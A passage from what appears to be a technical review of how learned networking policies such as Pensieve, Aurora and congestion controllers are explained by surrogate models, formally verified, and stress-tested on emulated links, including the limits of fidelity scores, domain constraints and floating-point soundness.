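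An explanation can use the right concepts but give them the wrong importance. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested this on image classifiers, using methods that discover concepts automatically. They started with a perfect explanation of a classifier's last layer, which is the layer's own weights. They then kept the concepts but replaced their importances with random numbers. The resulting surrogate still chose the same class as the classifier 97.5% of the time, but 86% of its total probability would have to move to different classes to match the classifier's probabilities.

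Published methods had the same problem to a lesser degree. One of the seven that Kumar and Ahuja tested chose the same class 98.9% of the time but put 63% of the probability in the wrong place. Even the best of the seven misplaced about 20%.

These results show that a score based only on the top choice can miss a very serious error. This matters for a policy like Pensieve, which picks one of six bitrates at random according to their probabilities. A surrogate could match the most likely bitrate every time and still give very inaccurate probabilities for the others. The results don't show that Agua's explanations are wrong, because they concern vision models and Agua trains its weights to reproduce the policy's outputs.

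### Three rules from a log

A language model can also summarise a policy's behaviour directly. Qin, Wang and Shangguan (2026), in *CCA Reimagined*, used GPT-4o-mini as a congestion controller. It reads recent delays, throughputs, window sizes and retransmissions, and chooses the next congestion window. To understand what it was doing, they recorded its inputs and decisions in simulations of one network trace, QTrain, and asked a different model, GPT-5, to turn the log into an algorithm. The result comes down to three rules:

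1. If packets have been retransmitted, shrink the window at once, and shrink it more if the losses are heavy or persistent.
2. If delay and throughput look stable, occasionally enlarge the window a little.
3. If the signals are ambiguous, leave the window alone.

This is much easier to read than a tree with 61 nodes. Qin, Wang and Shangguan report that the rules closely match the controller's behaviour on QTrain, but they don't give a fidelity figure. An engineer could get one by programming the rules, running them on the logged inputs and counting how often they choose the same window as the controller. A stronger test would use the paper's other traces, because rules written from one log may match the controller less closely on other inputs.

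The summary also leaves out the numbers that a verification query needs, such as how much delay can vary and still count as stable. With those numbers, the rules would be an ordinary congestion controller, which an engineer could analyse without a neural-network verifier. But the analysis would apply only to a sender that runs the rules instead of the language model.

### Why high fidelity is not a guarantee

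Patel and colleagues state that Agua, like Metis and Trustee, "cannot provide exact guarantees". A surrogate's high fidelity can be weak evidence that the policy has a particular property. Suppose an operator wants to be sure that a policy never picks the top bitrate with less than 4 seconds of buffered video. The surrogate never does this, and it matches the policy on 97% of test inputs. If the buffer is that low in 2% of those inputs, the surrogate could be wrong about all of them and still have 97% fidelity.

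More generally, if fidelity is *F* and the rule's precondition covers a share *q* of the test inputs, fidelity within the precondition could be as low as

1 − (1 − *F*)/*q*,

or zero if that is negative. At 97% fidelity, this is 70% for a rule that covers a tenth of the inputs, 40% for one that covers a twentieth, and zero for one that covers 3% or less. Operators often want rules about rare and dangerous situations, which is where overall fidelity tells them least.

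An engineer can do better by measuring fidelity only on inputs that satisfy the precondition, but a finite test can still miss violations. Agua agreed with LUCID on all 450 test inputs. If the two disagreed on one input in 150, a test of that size would still have about a 5% chance of finding no disagreement. An attacker can also choose traffic that looks nothing like the test data.

Small errors also add up over a session. If a surrogate matches 97% of a video player's decisions and its errors are independent, it has only a 22% chance of matching all the decisions in a 50-chunk video. This is why Metis keeps collecting data from situations where the tree has deviated from the original policy.

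A proof about a surrogate covers the running system if the engineer deploys the surrogate instead of the policy. Metis was designed with this use in mind. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* reports that replacing the neural network with a tree reduced performance by less than 2% for both Pensieve and AuTO, a system that schedules network traffic. If the tree takes its inputs in seconds and megabits, an operator's rule needs no translation and can be checked against 200 boxes almost instantly.

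Replacing a neural network with a readable model won't work everywhere. Jacobs and colleagues consider it generally impractical in network security. Trustee's tree for Aurora matched fewer than a quarter of Aurora's decisions. A tree can disagree with a policy and still perform well, but someone would have to test its performance before deploying it.

The alternative is to keep the policy and prove a limit on how much its scores can differ from the surrogate's. Suppose that for every input in a region, each of the surrogate's scores is within 0.1 of the policy's. If the surrogate scores one bitrate more than 0.2 above another throughout the region, the policy must rank them the same way. Testing can't prove that the limit holds for every input, but a solver can by comparing both models in one query, much as diffRL can compare a policy with a trusted baseline. Because that query contains the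 whole policy, it may well be harder to solve than a direct check of the operator's rule. The extra work is worthwhile mainly if the engineer will use the same surrogate to check many rules.

A decision tree that approximates the policy can be checked one leaf at a time, because each leaf assigns one fixed action to a box of inputs. For each leaf, an engineer could use a solver to check whether the policy ever chooses a different action inside that box. If it never does, the tree matches the policy throughout the box, and any rule proved for that leaf also holds for the policy there. Otherwise, the solver returns an input on which the two disagree. Even if only half of the 200 leaves passed, the operator would know which leaves to rely on.

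Agua's concepts are harder to use in a proof. An engineer could attach the concept network δ to the policy as extra layers, as can be done with an encoder, and use a solver to check whether the policy ever picks the top bitrate when δ rates "Rapidly Depleting Buffer" as high. However, the solver would have to approximate a normalisation step in δ that isn't piecewise linear. The proof would also cover only the situations that δ rates as high. If δ gave a low rating to some situations where the buffer was depleting rapidly, the policy could still pick the top bitrate in them, and the solver would not detect it.

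### Using explanations to find properties

Explanations are more useful before verification, when an engineer has to decide what to check. Agua's explanation of Aurora's sharp rate cuts suggests checking whether Aurora can make such cuts in the excellent conditions that Eliyahu and colleagues defined. They had already found a copy of Aurora that slows down in those conditions. That copy and the one Agua explained came from different training runs, so the faults may be unrelated, but an engineer who had seen only Agua's explanation would have known to look there.

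A tree's thresholds can also help an engineer choose numbers for a rule. If Metis splits at a buffer of 6 seconds, the policy probably changes its behaviour near 6 seconds, so the engineer can start the search there. If the concepts that appear in live traffic change, the ranges in older queries may no longer cover the conditions the policy runs in.

A surrogate also makes it easier to search for violations. An engineer can check a tree's 200 leaves for any that break the operator's rule, pick a realistic situation from each of those, and run the real policy on it. If the policy also breaks the rule, the engineer has found a counterexample, however low the surrogate's fidelity is.

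## Whether a result about features holds in a running network

The inputs that a solver searches rarely match the ones that a running network produces, so the engineer has to choose between including extra inputs and leaving some out. Extra inputs keep proofs valid but can lead to spurious counterexamples, while missing inputs can hide a real fault.

### Inputs that contradict each other

Two of Pensieve's inputs, throughput and download time, come from the same download, so one largely determines the other. Suppose the player has just fetched a 4-second chunk encoded at 1,200 kilobits per second, which is about 4.8 megabits of data. If the download took 2 seconds, the throughput was 2.4 megabits per second. A solver that treats these inputs as free variables might return that throughput with a download time of 8 seconds. No connection could produce this input, because the chunk would have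 to be 19.2 megabits, four times its real size and more than a typical chunk holds even at the top bitrate (17.2 megabits).

The policy was never trained to handle inputs that were absent from its training data, so a search for bad behaviour may turn up many of them.

Throughput and download time are less tightly linked for older chunks. Pensieve receives the bitrate of the last chunk but not of the seven before it, so for those seven the product of throughput and time could match the chunk size at any of the six bitrates, anywhere from about 1.2 to 17.2 megabits.

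Dethise and colleagues describe throughput, latency and previous bitrate as "co-dependent", but their tests of missing measurements vary one kind of input while holding the others fixed. That is reasonable for studying faulty measurements, because a broken timer would give download times that don't match the measured throughput. It doesn't work for studying changes in the connection, which would affect both inputs. Their proof that the last four download times can't change the decision in the steady situation keeps throughput constant, so it covers broken timers and histories in which earlier chunks had different sizes, but not a connection that speeds up or slows down. The diffRL rule about rising throughput has the same limitation.

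### Excluding impossible inputs

One remedy is to add *domain constraints*, which Dethise and colleagues define as facts about the system that no situation can violate. Their tool can infer some of these from a dataset. If a variable has fewer distinct values in the dataset than a threshold set by the user, the tool restricts it to those values. Otherwise, it uses the lowest and highest values as limits. This method can't find a gap in the middle of a range or a relation between two variables, so an engineer has to add those by hand.

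An inferred limit may reflect the dataset rather than the system. A buffer can't hold more than its capacity, so excluding larger values loses nothing. But if the fastest recorded connection ran at 6 megabits per second, excluding higher values leaves out every viewer with a faster connection. The solver would report the property as proved in either case.

A constraint that looks like simple arithmetic can be too strict. Early in a video, Pensieve lacks a full download history, and Eliyahu and colleagues set the missing entries to zero. If an engineer required each past throughput times its download time to equal the size of a real chunk, these zeros would violate the constraint, and it would exclude every decision made after one to seven chunks, when the buffer has had little time to fill.

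The product of throughput and download time is also nonlinear, so a linear solver can only approximate it. For the 4.8-megabit chunk, a download time between 1.9 and 2.1 seconds implies a throughput between 2.29 and 2.53 megabits per second. If the engineer divides the download times into slices like this one and gives the solver the matching throughput range for each, the query includes all the real combinations. It still allows some impossible ones, but their products differ from the chunk size by only about 10%. Covering download times from 0.5 to 16 seconds this way takes about 35 slices for each past download.

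Eliyahu and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing one of the dependent inputs. At a download time of exactly 2 seconds, throughput is half the chunk's size, which is a linear relation. The engineer can then rule out contradictory values of throughput and chunk size, but a proof covers only downloads that take exactly 2 seconds. Repeating the query for other download times, as Kazak and colleagues did, leaves gaps between them. Using a narrow range around each value would close these gaps.

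To check sequences of decisions, whiRL uses a transition rule that must allow every step that can happen and may also allow some that can't. A proof therefore covers every real sequence of the length searched. For Pensieve, the rule requires that successive histories overlap, that the count of remaining chunks falls, and that the last bitrate and the chunk size implied by the last throughput match the policy's previous choice. It doesn't limit how quickly the connection can change, so a counterexample might involve a connection that drops from 50 megabits per second to 0.3 and recovers one chunk later.

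Eliyahu and colleagues point out that every counterexample is genuine if the transition rule is exact. On a shared network, the next measurement depends on other people's traffic, so an exact rule is probably impossible to write. Zangooei and colleagues suggest tightening the ranges to rule out a counterexample that seems uncommon. This is safe if the input is impossible, but a rare input can still occur and the new proof will not cover it, so the operator should know that it was excluded.

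### From features back to packets

To reproduce a counterexample in a running network, an engineer has to find traffic that produces its features, even if the counterexample satisfies every constraint the engineer can think of. Security researchers are familiar with this problem, because an attacker who wants to evade a detector has to send packets or files rather than feature vectors.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) describes the *inverse feature-mapping problem*. An attacker can compute a real object's features and work out how to change them to fool the detector, but there is generally no one-to-one mapping from the changed features back to an object. The attacker has to search among real objects instead, using the features as a rough guide, and the resulting object has to be realistic.

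*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on attacks against industrial intrusion detection, summarises the conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues set for such an object. The attacker must be able to make the change, the object must keep its meaning, the effect must survive preprocessing, and the result must look plausible. Changing a real object also affects other features. Padding packets to raise their average size, for example, also raises the total number of bytes. The paper says that success rates measured on features therefore systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve with real objects.

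Like networking policies, many intrusion detectors receive summary statistics. These describe a *flow*, the packets that belong to one connection. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) tests detectors by moving the features of malicious flows towards those of the average harmless flow. Moving them in a straight line can produce negative byte counts or fractions of a packet, so the test adjusts the results to plausible values. The paper warns that an attacker still might not be able to produce the adjusted flow.

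Even requiring related features to agree with each other may not rule out impossible inputs. Suppose a flow has three packets, with a smallest size of 400 bytes, a largest of 600, a mean of 500 and a total of 1,500, which equals the count times the mean. The remaining packet must be 500 bytes, so the standard deviation is about 82 bytes. A solver given only the range of each feature and the relation between total, count and mean could choose a standard deviation of 20, which is impossible for this flow.

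Writing traffic to a packet-capture file and parsing it again can also make adversarial changes less effective, as *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found. The paper cautions that future attacks might survive this process.

Nassiri and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, change standardised flow features without checking whether any protocol allows the result. They treat successful attacks as evidence of weaknesses in the model, not as evidence that the traffic could exist. A solver's counterexample should be interpreted the same way until someone reproduces it in a running network.

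A proof that covers a region of feature vectors still holds if some of those vectors can never occur. But a proof of robustness around recorded inputs covers only their close neighbours, and new traffic may look quite different. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) tested four attack detectors. Under the strongest feature changes tested, they still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of attacks. When Zaro held back whole families of attacks from training, the average detection rate on those families was 76.2% for the best detector and 22.8% for the worst. These results come from tests of classifiers rather than proofs about policies, but they are a good reason not to treat robustness to small changes as evidence about unfamiliar conditions.

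For some policies, it is fairly easy to find network conditions that produce a given history of features. On a link with almost no buffer, where delay stays close to its minimum, Aurora's sending ratio is roughly its sending rate divided by the link's capacity. If Aurora sends at 12 megabits per second, capacities of 6, 4 and 5 megabits per second give ratios of 2, 3 and 2.4. An emulator that adjusted the capacity to Aurora's current rate could probably reproduce the histories of heavy loss in which Eliyahu and colleagues found that Aurora doesn't slow down. Adjusting the capacity would not reproduce Pensieve's 8-second download at 2.4 megabits per second.

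### When the running system computes something else

A proof that covers every realistic input is still about a mathematical function, and the deployed program may compute a slightly different one. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that *theoretical soundness*, which concerns the network computed with perfect precision, does not imply *practical soundness*, which concerns the outputs of the deployed network.

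The difference comes from floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the order of operations matters. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits gets 1,000 when it adds 4 to 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 then leaves 0. If it subtracts 1,000 from 1,000 first and then adds 4, it gets 4. Real computers keep many more digits, so the differences are smaller, but they still occur. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once.

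Szász and colleagues tested well-known verifiers on networks designed to behave differently in different environments, and found that none of the verifiers was sound in practice. This is a serious problem for an operator who receives a policy from a supplier they don't trust. It matters less for an honestly trained policy, for which rounding should matter mainly when two scores are nearly equal. For such a policy, the engineer can ask the solver to prove that one score beats another by a margin, such as 0.001, that is larger than the device's rounding error. Somebody has to establish the size of that error separately, because CPLEX's precision of 10⁻⁸, mentioned earlier, applies to the solver's arithmetic and not the video player's.

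Szász and colleagues offer no practically sound verifier, and they expect any such tool to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. If the environment always performs the operations in the same order, a tool that computes output ranges can be sound if it uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. They also mention an alternative, fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error can be bounded.

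For an honest policy, the code around the network probably causes trouble more often than rounding does. The deployed program might use stale normalisation constants, pad a missing history differently than the proof assumes, or measure a quantity slightly differently. Suppose an engineer proves a rule for throughputs of at most 1 megabit per second, counting only video data, but the player also counts the 40 bytes of headers in every 1,500-byte packet. This raises the measured throughput by 2.7%. When a connection delivers 0.99 megabits of video per second, the policy then receives 1.017 as its input, which is outside the region that the solver checked.

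Code that runs after the network can matter just as much. A hand-written check may override a bad decision, so the system can obey a rule that the policy breaks. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest adding such checks to whiRL's transition rule, so that a property covers the whole system. To check the code that runs before the network, an engineer can feed the same raw measurements to the deployed program and to the model in the query, then compare the numbers that reach the network. This would quickly expose a wrong unit or an outdated constant, though agreement on recorded data isn't a proof.

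### Testing the network itself

CCLab avoids most of these problems by changing the link instead of the controller. Chen and colleagues run real controller implementations on Mahimahi, an emulator that sends real packets over simulated links. The measurements are therefore as consistent with each other as those from a real network, and the test includes the controller's preprocessing and arithmetic. CCLab's adversary, itself a learned policy, sets the link's bandwidth at each step to between 1 and 96 megabits per second. Each failure comes with a trace, a record of bandwidth over time that an operator can read and replay.

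CCLab can also distort the measured minimum round-trip time directly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes an unrealistically powerful attacker, and use it mainly to find out which measurements a controller depends on. Distortions of up to 5% reduced Canopy's utilisation only from 94.32% to 94.22%, but Yang and colleagues' verifier often failed to certify robustness to 5% errors in delay. The tests distorted different delay measurements and may have used different trained models, so the results aren't directly comparable. They don't contradict each other, though, because a controller can change its window by more than the property allows and still fill the link.

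Tests on the network need their own limits on what counts as realistic. An adversary that was free to choose any bandwidth switched it between 1 and 96 megabits per second from one step to the next, which would defeat almost any controller. Chen and colleagues therefore limited the average change per step over a sliding window, to 48 megabits per second in the main experiment. This limit is still loose, since it allows a link to alternate between 1 and 49 megabits per second at every step. But an operator can judge from experience whether it is realistic, which is much harder for a combination of 30 ratios and gradients.

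The adversary also needed a careful definition of failure. When it was rewarded for the opposite of the controller's own reward, it raised the delay of Canopy and Orca but lowered the utilisation of BBR and Vegas, so the results were hard to compare. The final version tries to lower utilisation and is penalised whenever queuing delay is below the controller's normal level. Without this penalty, it could succeed by making the controller send less and keep the queue short, which might be a reasonable trade of utilisation for lower delay.

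The results also show how far this kind of search can be from finding the worst case. The table gives each controller's utilisation on random traces, on the trace built by an adversary trained against it, and on the most damaging trace built against any of the six controllers.

| Controller | Random traces | Trace built against it | Most damaging trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 95.58% | 85.49% | 83.45% |
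| Canopy | 89.69% | 82.72% | 82.72% |
| CUBIC | 94.50% | 86.79% | 75.68% |
| Vegas | 65.16% | 48.42% | 48.42% |
| TCP Illinois | 98.69% | 83.60% | 80.25% |
| TCP LP | 85.58% | 75.40% | 55.95% |

Four of the six controllers did worse on a trace built against a different controller than on the trace built against them. The adversary trained to defeat TCP LP produced a trace more than 19 percentage points less damaging than the worst one found. Queuing delay stayed above the normal level on all of these traces, so the adversaries' rules allowed them. There may well be worse traces that none of the adversaries found. A solver that proved a limit for a whole region would remove this doubt, but only for that region and the function it checked.

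A failure found by a test is much easier to understand than a feature vector. TCP LP is a hand-designed controller for background traffic that is meant to use only spare capacity and backs off when delay rises. In the trace Chen and colleagues examined, bandwidth repeatedly climbs to a peak and then falls. Each fall leaves some packets waiting in the queue, and the delay builds up over several cycles until TCP LP sharply cuts its window, even when capacity is available again. Orca reached about 93% utilisation on the same trace.

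These tests cover a narrow range of networks. The link's base delay was always 10 milliseconds, its buffer always held twice the data the link can carry in one round trip, and the adversary could change only the bandwidth. A controller that fails on links with very small buffers, as Aurora does under one of Eliyahu and colleagues' rules, could pass every test.

### Evidence that would decide between them

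The disagreement between the approaches is partly about how often a solver's counterexample can happen on a real link, which nobody seems to have measured. Researchers could estimate this by collecting several hundred counterexamples to a few rules for one controller, such as the ReLU version of Aurora. They would then use an adversary like CCLab's, with control over capacity, delay, loss and buffer size, to try to reproduce each history on an emulated link to within a small tolerance.

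The share of cases reproduced would be a lower bound on the share that are genuine, because a failed attempt doesn't prove that a history is impossible. If the reproduced share were high, and those cases noticeably hurt performance, solvers would be a good way to find faults. If it stayed low even with a strong adversary, engineers would do better to look for faults by testing the network and use solvers mainly for proofs.

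The same experiment could check the proofs. The researchers would log every input that reached the controller during the tests, along with the raw measurements behind it. If the controller broke a rule on an input inside a region that the solver had declared safe, either the deployed program differs from the verified function or the solver made an error. If a situation satisfied the operator's precondition but its input lay outside that region, either the domain constraints or the translation of the rule was too narrow. Neither Eliyahu and colleagues nor Dethise and colleagues report these checks, although comparing logs with a verified region requires no solver and very little computing time.
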